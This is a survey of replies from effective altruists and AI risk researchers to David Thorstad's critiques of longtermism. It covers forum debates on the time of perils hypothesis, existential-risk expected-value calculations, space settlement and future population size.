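# Replies to David Thorstad from effective altruists and AI risk researchers

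## What Thorstad argued and how his critics answered

David Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University and a critic of longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the effects on the far future matter most. Strong versions hold that those effects outweigh everything else. The view developed within effective altruism, a movement Thorstad knows first-hand, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He finished his doctorate at Harvard in 2020 and, according to his curriculum vitae, spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute before moving to Vanderbilt in August 2023. The institute, which ran from 2018 to 2025 according to its *History of GPI*, studied unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he took up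 longtermism because the Oxford job called for it, and kept working on it because it is influential.

Most of his work on the subject concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermists usually base their case for reducing such risks on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard defence of strong longtermism is *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves, a former director of the institute, and William MacAskill. At one point they suppose that a hundred trillion people (10¹⁴) are still to live. Cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸, or a million lives. Thorstad usually disputes a number in a calculation of this kind.

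Thorstad publishes in philosophy journals and on his blog, Reflective Altruism. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) said that he liked much about effective altruism and had started the blog to discuss the views and practices he did not like. He posted the update on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion board, where most of the replies to him also appear.

Four of Thorstad's works drew most of the replies. In "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils", published in a journal as "High Risk, Low Reward", he argues that a high level of existential risk, such as 20% this century, makes reducing that risk less valuable, because people who escape one catastrophe will probably soon meet another. Longtermists' best response is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably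 false.

In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", published in the journal *Ethics*, Thorstad argues that longtermists miscalculate the value of reducing existential risk. He says they confuse risk over the whole future with risk over a short period, and ignore both background risk from other sources and how populations grow and shrink. He holds that correcting these mistakes can make ordinary charity the better option, even in some of the longtermists' own models.

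"Against the Singularity Hypothesis" disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind this claim are poorly supported and that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom do not successfully defend it. His blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" challenges particular risk estimates, including those for climate and biological risks by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, and those in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

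Thorstad does not present any of these arguments as decisive. In the Into AI Safety interview, he said that he distrusts "one shot objections" to longtermism and that his planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, will combine many modest ones instead. A critic can therefore fully answer one of his papers without refuting most of his case.

### The forum question of May 2025

By 2025 some forum readers were wondering whether anyone had answered Thorstad, and on 21 May David Mathers asked directly in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025). Mathers knew of discussion in forum comments but wanted an official or nearly official response from a leading organisation or a leading longtermist. He thought this mattered in practice because 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, had gone almost entirely over to AI risk, partly on longtermist grounds, and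 the foundation Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on projects that might be among the best uses of money only if longtermism is true. He also saw little point in a movement soliciting serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. But he thought Thorstad had looked hard for errors that inflate the size of the future and probably less hard for errors that shrink it.

Most of the replies pointed to other writing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, linked to a comment by Carl Shulman. Leonard Dung suggested a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which Mathers noted was older than Thorstad's blog posts. The paper is a general discussion of whether anyone can predict the far future well enough for longtermism to work, and Dung himself thought it did not really negate Thorstad's arguments.

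Philip Trammell, an economist who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, gave the answer with the most votes, which received more than the question itself. He wrote that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism, or against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". In his account, people who knew the earlier literature skimmed the papers, found nothing new and moved on, and newcomers took their silence to mean that no response existed. Trammell worked through one example of an earlier refutation, but a claim about all the important arguments needs a good deal more support.

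### The dispute over "The Scope of Longtermism"

In *The scope of longtermism*, which he first circulated in 2021, Thorstad asks in how many decisions the best option is best because of its far-future effects. He targets a "swamping" version of longtermism, in which an option qualifies if its expected long-term benefits are close to the highest available and larger than the expected short-term effects of any option. He thinks few decisions contain such an option, and he gives three reasons.

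He calls one of them rapid diminution: large long-term effects may be so improbable that they add almost nothing to expected value. Suppose the possible long-term effects of an action follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million. As evidence that effects tend to fade, Thorstad cites research on the after-effects of historical events, including the finding that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. (Trammell objects that the bombs might have set both cities back permanently by some years on a growth path, in which case most of the effect is still to come.)

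Washing out is the tendency of possible good and bad effects to cancel when nobody has much evidence about which to expect. For example, the Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still very hard to say whether for better or worse. The remaining reason is option unawareness. Saving the sight of seventeen particular children, each treated on the right day, might improve the long-term course of the world, but a donor with $5,000 has no way to find them.

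Thorstad allows for exceptions, mainly the Space Guard Survey, a programme to track dangerous asteroids that the US Congress funded in the 1990s at a cost of about $70 million. Astronomers can forecast asteroid paths well, and extinction is permanent. For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts a longtermist estimate that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, assuming a low figure of 10¹³ future lives, compared with several thousand dollars per life for the best short-term charities. The $7 figure appears to be an error. Thorstad gives a 1-in-6,000 chance per century of an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre across, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact ends humanity. Multiplied by 10¹³ lives, those odds give roughly 1,700 lives for $70 million, or about $42,000 per life. The survey is as cost-effective as the best charities only if there are around 10¹⁴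 future lives, so even the most favourable case for longtermism depends on the size of the future population.

Trammell built his reply on this exception. Greaves and MacAskill name two organisations that work on asteroid risk and take private donations, the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation. Let G be the short-term good that a dollar does at the top charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and suppose that GiveWell has found the best short-term use of money. If a dollar for asteroid monitoring does more than 2G of good overall, then so does the best use of the dollar. At most G of that good can come in the short term, so more than G must come later, which makes the far future decisive whenever someone chooses where to give a dollar. Trammell pointed out that none of Thorstad's three reasons undermines this argument, because it holds even if the effects of most actions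 fade or wash out, as long as those of one available action do not.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Whether asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good is an empirical question, and Greaves and MacAskill give figures for three guesses at the expected number of future people. They assume a 1-in-150-million chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century, a 1% chance that it would cause extinction, a 5% cut in that danger if astronomers see it coming, and a cost of $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids.

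| Expected future people | Lives per $100, asteroid detection | Lives per $100, AI safety | Lives per $100, bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 300,000 | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 0.3 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.025 |

On the low estimate, asteroid detection beats bednets by a factor of twelve, which supports Trammell's remark that the comparison holds even if the future is worth relatively little. On the restricted estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, bednets win by a factor of more than 800. Trammell's factor of two requires roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ expected future people. Anyone who expects fewer has to rely on other interventions, such as AI safety, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their figures there.

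Three commenters were unpersuaded. One, who writes as titotal, quoted Thorstad's recent statement that cases like the Space Guard Survey "are more special than they may appear", and said that Thorstad's objections apply much more strongly to causes such as AI risk. That is a fair reading of the paper. Thorstad argues that AI is a large, rich industry which even wealthy donors can hardly steer, and that attempts to steer it can backfire. He writes that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry more careful, and lost their seats on its board in late 2023. Trammell called titotal's point a non-sequitur. Thorstad's claim is about how many decisions longtermism governs, and asteroid monitoring is an option in every decision about where to give a dollar.

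Karthik Tadepalli then asked why longtermists do not donate to asteroid monitoring. Trammell answered that almost all of them think something else is even better, and that Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids to persuade people who doubt the alternatives. Tadepalli thought this looked like a motte and bailey, because the premises that hold for asteroids may not hold for AI. (In a motte and bailey, someone defends a modest claim when challenged and returns to a bold one afterwards.) Trammell replied that he was defending only the claim that an earlier paper had already rebutted the one under discussion, not AI work or longtermism itself.

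David T, a commenter who is not Thorstad, disputed the figures. He argued that if AI may soon end or transform the world, as most longtermists believe, a telescope programme protects perhaps three decades rather than a vast future, and that asteroid monitoring may already have the money it needs. Trammell called these "two perfectly reasonable arguments" against the premise that asteroid monitoring does twice as much good, and added that he could find nothing like them in Thorstad's paper.

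Trammell is nearly right about that. Thorstad does remark that other existential risks might greatly reduce the expected number of future lives, but he refers readers to his time of perils work for the argument and doesn't pursue it. Trammell therefore has the stronger argument about donors who are free to choose any cause, though it damages Thorstad's position less than the word "refuted" suggests. An earlier draft of *The scope of longtermism* on the forum allowed that longtermism may well hold for present-day philanthropists who are open to any cause, and challenged it in other decisions, such as the choice between two antimalaria programmes. The longtermists Greaves and Tarsney (2023) also observe, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of choice situations. Still, for effective altruists the free choice of where to give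 is the decision that matters most, and Thorstad can contest longtermism there only by attacking the value of reducing existential risk. He does so in other papers, which Trammell's example doesn't address.

### Why so few formal replies appeared

A commenter called JWS told Mathers that no major reply from a longtermist position had appeared since Thorstad's papers. JWS thought Trammell's explanation was wrong as sociology and that longtermism had simply lost momentum, first through a hostile reception among intellectuals in 2022 and then through the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. As evidence, JWS pointed out that the top eight forum posts under the "longtermism" tag were all about three years old and that only three of the top twenty were more recent. These rankings measure interest among forum users and somewhat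 favour older posts, which have had longer to collect votes. JWS also admitted to having no inside view of the Oxford philosophers.

Trammell replied "Fair enough" on 27 May and explained why researchers had not responded more. He said that at first the people who knew the arguments saw little to respond to. By the time Thorstad's work had spread and a response was clearly worth writing, the "small handful" of researchers who had been building the case for longtermism had mostly moved on. He thought FTX played a minor part in that. His impression was that they moved on mainly because AI progressed faster than they had expected, which convinced them that the most valuable philosophical work was now directly about AI. He also conceded that some of the arguments made by then were "genuinely novel", which is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that earlier work had dealt with everything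 important.

Thorstad's own habits probably played some part. He told Into AI Safety that people kept asking him to engage with forum posts, blog posts and chat threads, but that these did not meet his standard for a response. He preferred peer-reviewed papers. Trammell had emailed him an objection to the time of perils paper the previous November and written again in February. Thorstad answered that he had been too busy to consider it.

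## Replies on whether existential risk will fall

Toby Ord, who is on the other side of the debate, devised the model behind Thorstad's argument that high risk makes risk reduction less valuable. Thomas Adamczewski set it out at greater length in 2017. Thorstad at first credited both men with the model, but Adamczewski wrote on the EA Forum that it was "definitely the work of Ord". Most replies accept Thorstad's arithmetic but dispute his assumptions about later centuries.

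### The model

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) begins by assuming that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of an existential catastrophe, and that every such catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%.

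If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the gain is f·v, whatever r is. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the risk drops to 18%, so humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. Surviving is worth 5v, counting this century and the four more humanity can then expect, so the gain is 0.1v. With r at 2%, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century.

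Under the time of perils hypothesis, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for good to a lower level. The gain becomes

f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·S

where S is the value of a future at the lower risk. The first part never exceeds f·v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. Take r = 20% and f = 10% again, and let risk fall to 0.01% after three perilous centuries, this one included. S is then 9,999v, and the chance of surviving the other two perilous centuries is 64%. Multiplying 2% by 64% by 9,999v gives about 128v. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, the chance of surviving the other 49 is about 1 in 56,000, and the gain drops back to roughly 0.1v.

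The table gives the gain from a 10% cut when r is 20%. The three-century column follows from the formula, and the other figures are Thorstad's.

| Risk per century after the peril | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 1.3v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 12.8v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 128v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

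(Thorstad's text pairs the 160v figure with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and his own table both give 16v for that risk.) A large gain therefore depends on the perilous period lasting only a few centuries and risk then falling by several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad told forum readers that optimists about current risk should value reducing it more than pessimists do. A commenter pointed out that the reverse can be true if the perilous period is short. The term r(1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century and N is the number of perilous centuries, rises with r until r reaches 1/N. With three perilous centuries, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 19v if the risk is 2% and about 128v if it is 20%. Pessimism about current risk therefore doesn't weaken the longtermist's case if they are justified in believing that risk will soon fall, but whether anyone is justified in believing this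 is in dispute.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect existential risk to fall. One is that humanity may become wiser, as Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope. Thorstad thinks this proposal lacks detail. Uniting the world under one government, for example, would give the largest countries at most twenty times as much reason to reduce risk, but the pessimist needs risk to drop from 20% to something like 0.01%.

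The second is a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they move labour and research into safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad rates this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that most pessimists blame technology rather than consumption, that safety technology can itself be dangerous (the ability to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also be used to send one towards it), and that the result assumes societies allocate their resources optimally. The third ground he considers is space settlement, which drew several replies.

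### Objections to constant risk

Thorstad posted a summary of the paper on the EA Forum in August 2022. He defined existential risk pessimism there as high risk per century. A commenter named Michael objected that the estimates Thorstad cited concern only this century. Another commenter noted that Ord gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Thorstad agreed that his wording was a bit misleading. He said the paper could be read as showing that pessimists should probably accept the time of perils hypothesis.

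Mark Xu thought Thorstad's argument depended mostly on the assumption that risk stays constant, even at the low level that follows the period of peril. A risk of 0.01% per century leaves practically no chance of lasting ten billion years, which struck Xu as absurd. He expected risk to fall as the population grows, since extinction requires everyone to die, and as people grow richer and spend more on staying alive. Engineers routinely reduce failure rates by huge factors in this way. He allowed for one exception, which is that a larger population would increase the risk if a single person who wanted to destroy the world could do so. Pessimists fear something close to this from engineered pandemics.

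Thorstad doubted that population growth would change his conclusions much. He told Xu that in most models humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk keeps falling exponentially or faster, and at a high enough rate. Aschenbrenner gives a mechanism for the exponential fall, but he assumes the rate in his theorem rather than deriving it. Thorstad asked Xu to write down a model of his own.

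Existential risk can decline more slowly than Thorstad suggested and still leave humanity a good chance of surviving. If the risk in the nth century from now is 20% divided by n², which declines much more slowly than an exponential, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 70%. Someone still has to explain why risk would decline at all.

Xu also questioned the model's assumptions about value. Judging by the share of the sun's energy that people use, he thought humanity's long-run value per century might be at least a billion times this century's value. He proposed logistic growth, in which value climbs steeply and then levels off. With such growth, pessimists could place a high value on reducing risk even if risk never fell. If the value of a century jumped to a billion v after ten centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about ten million v, even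 if risk stayed at 20% for ever.

Thorstad replied that he had not considered logistic growth and that it could be interesting to work through. The journal version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, adds an appendix on cubic and exponential growth, but not logistic growth. Under cubic growth, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth 60.5v. Thorstad dismisses endless exponential growth as implausible because, at 2.1% a year, income per head would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. That objection does not apply to logistic growth, which levels off. His other cautions still do, since demographers expect the population to shrink and growth has to begin soon to help a pessimist.

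Another commenter objected on statistical grounds to the assumption that risk stays constant. If humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk per century was probably below 10% all along, because surviving that long at 10% would take a lot of luck. The risk in the 80th century is therefore probably below 10% too. In the same way, a sports team that wins far more games than forecasters expected was probably better than they thought.

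This is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it does not by itself make cutting today's risk more valuable. A 10% cut is worth 0.1v whether risk is permanently 20% or permanently 0.01%, so uncertainty between the two does not change its value. The large gains come from worlds where risk is high now and low later. One participant in the thread passed on a friend's warning that it is easy to mistakenly combine the risk reduction from permanently dangerous worlds with the long future of permanently safe ones.

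### How surprising a fall would be

A forum user called weeatquince asked what follows if the hypothesis has only a small chance of being true. Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version being true would often be enough to give risk reduction astronomical value, but he thought that even this probability needed an argument. Under the hypothesis, risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon drop to almost nothing and will stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that, so he would expect people to give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million, perhaps below one in a billion, before hearing any reasons for it. He added that a world where risk falls but occasionally flares up again is worth far less than one where it stays low.

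One commenter answered that every alternative is surprising too. If risk had always been high, humanity would probably not be here, so anyone who accepts that it is high now must choose between "low, then high for ever" and "low, then high, then low". The commenter saw no reason to think the first much more likely, and wanted strong arguments for it before giving the second a probability of less than 10%.

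A second commenter disagreed, arguing that only some versions of "high, then low" have the short peril and the very low later risk that longtermists need. If risk oscillates slowly, drifts at random, or changes suddenly but rarely, high risk now suggests high risk later. The first commenter then called the neglect of oscillation "a pretty large mistake" and granted that general considerations alone might support odds of between 9 to 1 and 999 to 1 against the hypothesis, but not the much longer odds that Thorstad had in mind. Even odds of 999 to 1 against imply a probability of 0.1%, a thousand times higher than one in a million. The range also includes the 1% that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, considers sufficient.

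The first commenter also compared existential risk to risks in an individual life. People who survive an infection or a shooting usually return to about their old level of danger, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death period after period. But survivors rarely end up much safer than they were before, which counts against the idea that existential risk will fall permanently to almost nothing. The second commenter doubted that the exercise was very useful, because technology drives these risks and nobody can forecast them without looking closely at technology. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to Thorstad's figure of one in a billion and to his critics' figures.

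### Shulman's list and space settlement

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gave the kind of positive reasons Thorstad was asking for, though not in reply to him. Shulman posted them on 2 September 2022 under a different forum post, *The discount rate is not zero*, and someone copied them into Thorstad's thread. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* page now quotes them.

Shulman thinks that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and advanced technology to let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats. Local production would make economies easier to rebuild, and space colonies would protect against local disruption. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and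 AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%, and says the opposing argument requires more than 99% confidence that it will never be reached.

If he is right about the 50%, the 128v in the worked example falls only to about 64v. The list, though, gives each item only a line or so. Protection from natural disasters would remove little of the risk a pessimist expects, since Ord puts all natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century. Defence against biological threats matters far more, and neither version of Thorstad's paper discusses it. Shulman relies mainly on AI to make safety last for billions of years.

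Thorstad accepts that space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but pessimists about existential risk worry mostly about AI and engineered pandemics. He finds it hard to believe that a machine could take over all life on Earth and then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars, or that people able to infect everyone on Earth could not get the pathogen to another planet. Settlements many light years away would be safer, but they would come too late to keep the period of high risk short.

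Commenters thought Thorstad was underrating the pace of space settlement. One suggested that the number of self-sustaining colonies could double every century, and that about ten of them would reduce the risk from any catastrophe not aimed at all of them to practically nothing. People on Mars would also have warning of a pandemic on Earth and would already live behind airlocks. Another commenter pointed out that some of the pandemic risk comes from laboratory accidents, in which nobody would be trying to spread the pathogen to other planets.

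Thorstad answered that doubling the number of settled planets every century would mean settling more than a million within twenty centuries, although the nearest star system is over four light years away. The commenter replied that asteroids and artificial habitats would do as well as planets. Thorstad agreed that colonies would help with many disasters that fall short of extinction, and said COVID might well not have reached Mars. But he said the pessimist has stranger cases in mind, such as a virus that lies dormant until it has infected everybody, and that anyone who managed that could probably infect some travellers to Mars. The commenter thought that extra colonies would at least give people more time to detect the virus.

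Thorstad is more persuasive here about deliberate attacks, and his critics are more persuasive about accidents. A third commenter doubted that colonies would reduce risk at all, because distant settlements could send weapons to one another and would struggle to build trust.

### One-off dangers and the role of AI

The commenter who wanted ten colonies also suggested that AI is a different sort of danger. On this view, people will eventually create a superhuman AI, and if it does not destroy humanity, a later AI will have trouble doing so because it will face a rival of similar intelligence with a head start. Writers on existential risk call this a transition risk, as opposed to a state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, which continues for as long as the weapons exist.

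The distinction alone helps the pessimist very little. Thorstad mentioned in the thread that Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from pandemics and other or unforeseen human causes at 8.6%. If the AI risk disappears after one century and the 8.6% remains, the future is worth only about eleven centuries. If colonies removed every risk except a recurring 10% from AI, it would be worth nine centuries. As the commenter noticed, the two arguments are much stronger together, because AI risk would pass by itself and colonies would remove much of the rest.

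Many longtermists go further and expect a well-designed AI to remove the other dangers. Thorstad set this argument aside, explaining in a footnote to both versions of the paper that it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address there. A commenter argued that any AI able to kill people on other planets could also make them much safer if it were aligned. Thorstad replied that this supported his own conclusion about the importance of getting AI right, and that views about AI "might end up doing a lot of heavy lifting" for the astronomical value thesis. He asked readers to treat the question as open and mentioned his work in progress on the singularity hypothesis.

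Leaving the argument out is reasonable in a short paper, but it limits what the paper can establish, because many of Thorstad's opponents rely on it. The argument is also hard to defend. One sympathetic commenter observed that the AI would have to keep good values for millions of years and cooperate with AIs in distant colonies whose values might differ. Another complained that Thorstad had refuted only a few particular arguments that leave AI out, and that people might organise themselves into political systems stable enough to keep existential risk low.

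### Rendall's broader critique

Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspected that humanity will not last in the long run without some fundamental change, because existential risks seem to be multiplying. About a week later, he published a broader critique on the forum, which began with the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years. Rendall found the first figure plausible and the second much too low.

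He argued that AI should not be treated as a constant risk, because it may be a transition risk or no risk at all. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it will never kill anyone. He also cited the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Over long periods, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the lower estimate. If the two estimates are equally credible, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 18%. Even so, a constant risk at Ng's rate makes the whole future worth only about a hundred centuries like this one. The lower rate raises the value of removing any one danger, as Rendall says, but that value is not astronomical unless later centuries are worth far more than this one.

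Rendall's main claim was that something, perhaps a benign AI or space settlement, has a 5 or 10% chance of securing humanity's long-term survival. He quoted the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that it was his subjective judgement and that he was more open to a higher figure than a lower one. Beckstead's warning is reasonable, but it does not support a particular number, and Thorstad had asked for an argument that does. Rendall also pointed out that most catastrophes, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, whose lives people today can still make better or worse.

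### Where the dispute was left

Thorstad softened his wording between the two versions of his paper. In 2022 he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In *High risk, low reward* he calls it questionable and "not well supported", which fits his evidence better, since in both versions he finds the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive and offers little direct evidence against it. His treatment of wisdom, economic growth and space and his footnote on AI are otherwise almost unchanged. He had already told forum readers in 2022 that the astronomical value thesis could well be true.

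In October 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a report on using the hypothesis to argue for prioritising existential risk.

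## Replies on the size of the future and on small probabilities

The value of preventing extinction depends on how many people would live if humanity survived and on how long the danger lasts. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) disputes only longtermists' calculations of this value. He grants most of their ethics, including the view that adding happy people makes the world better. He leaves the time of perils hypothesis almost entirely out of the paper, although his critics' main reply depends on it.

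### The three alleged mistakes

Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that "risk" here means cumulative risk, the chance of dying out at any point in those billion years. Even if the risk were only 0.001% per thousand years, the chance of surviving a billion years would be (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.0045%. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, and many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk requires the risk per century to fall by about five orders of magnitude, and later generations would have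 to keep it that low.

The next alleged mistake is ignoring the background risk from other sources. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the money would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% in every century, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with a total existential risk of 20% per century, and then again assuming that the money lowers biological risk only in this century. The table gives the cost per year of life saved.

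| Biological extinctions expected per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, cutting only this century's biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

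(The stated inputs give $0.50, not $5, at the top of the first range.) GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100, so they are more cost-effective than biosecurity on every estimate in the last column. If total risk is only 1% per century, biosecurity is again more cost-effective than those charities on the most favourable of the three estimates.

Finally, Thorstad says that longtermists ignore population dynamics. They often multiply the number of people a region could support by the time people could live there. MacAskill, for example, pictures five million stick figures, each representing ten billion future people. But people in rich countries have fewer children, and demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will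 ever live, or two to three stick figures. Thorstad accepts that this projection may be wrong, but says that someone who rejects it still has no reason to expect a population close to the maximum.

### Bentham's Bulldog on orders of magnitude

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, thinks these corrections are far too small to matter. Bostrom has suggested that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. If that figure has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and cutting extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ adds 10²⁸ lives. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first, the gain falls by a factor of 100, to 10²⁶ lives. If there is also only a 1% chance that people will try to create as large a population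 as possible, it falls by another factor of 100, to 10²⁴.

The blogger also tried a lower starting point, a 1% chance of 10³⁰ future people. Two corrections, each by a factor of 100, reduce the expected number of lives to 10²⁴, so reducing the risk by one in a billion still adds 10¹⁵ expected lives.

This is a good answer to part of Thorstad's complaint about cumulative risk. Bostrom's calculation requires some chance that risk will be very low in later centuries if humanity survives this one, but it does not require people today to lower that later risk. But this is the chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true, and the blogger offers little support for putting it at 10% beyond the remark that very advanced AI might eliminate extinction risk for billions of years.

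A separate argument in the same post does not depend on the hypothesis. Even a civilisation bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years might create enormous value each year, perhaps by running large numbers of happy digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that Thorstad's corrections might persuade someone who expects at most 10²⁰ future people and has other doubts about longtermism. But the blogger thinks even 10⁵² is far too low, because there is some chance of vastly larger or even infinite populations.

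The commenter mhendric thought the reply might succeed but would change the case for longtermism. Besides the dangerous technology and large future population that the original case needed, the new one needs a technology that removes every other risk if people handle it well. According to mhendric, funders and people who doubt that superintelligence is possible will find this less attractive, and hardly any serious expected value calculation accounts for these complications.

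Another commenter, Arepo, objected that if a small chance of an infinite future gives one action infinite expected value, it gives every other action infinite expected value too, since some such chance remains whatever anyone does. This objection defeats the appeal to infinity but does not affect calculations with finite values. Arepo also noted that in ordinary life expected value often declines as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason for astronomical rewards to be different. Even so, Arepo thought that a civilisation spread over several star systems would be almost impossible to destroy.

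### Fertility, digital minds and Tarsney's model

Ryan Greenblatt answered the fertility argument in the thread that Mathers started in May 2025. He said that various people, including longtermists, want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and that no group clearly opposes this. He also thought that natural selection would eventually raise today's low birth rate unless someone actively prevented it, because people who want more children will leave more descendants.

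Thorstad's paper already discusses selection. He notes that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the population. These are good reasons to doubt a recovery in the next few centuries, but much weaker reasons to doubt one over a million years. He comes close to agreeing with Greenblatt about digital minds. He leaves them out of his population estimates, but later says that a digital population programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than a human one to approach its maximum size.

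Vasco Grilo replied to Greenblatt that even if a huge and safe future is possible, a donor still has to make it more likely, and that he knew of no model showing how much reducing near-term extinction risk would do that. He wrote that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. The calculations above all leave out this possibility, because they assume that humanity, once saved, has the same prospects as if the danger had never existed.

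In the same thread, Leonard Dung suggested Christian Tarsney's model, which Thorstad's paper also reworks. Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One certainly produces 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that people then settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light until they die out. On these assumptions, the second option is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad argues that settlers would spend perhaps a thousand years filling each planet before moving on. This slows expansion to one two-hundredth of the speed of light and lowers the threshold to about 0.145%.

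Both thresholds treat the later risk as a single known number. As Dung remembered the paper, Tarsney also considers uncertainty about the model and its parameters, and this makes a large difference. While the settlers remain in the Milky Way, the value of survival is roughly proportional to s³/r⁴, where s is the speed of expansion and r is the annual risk. A risk ten times lower therefore makes survival ten thousand times more valuable, and even a 1% chance that the risk is that low contributes about a hundred times as much as the original estimate. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs".

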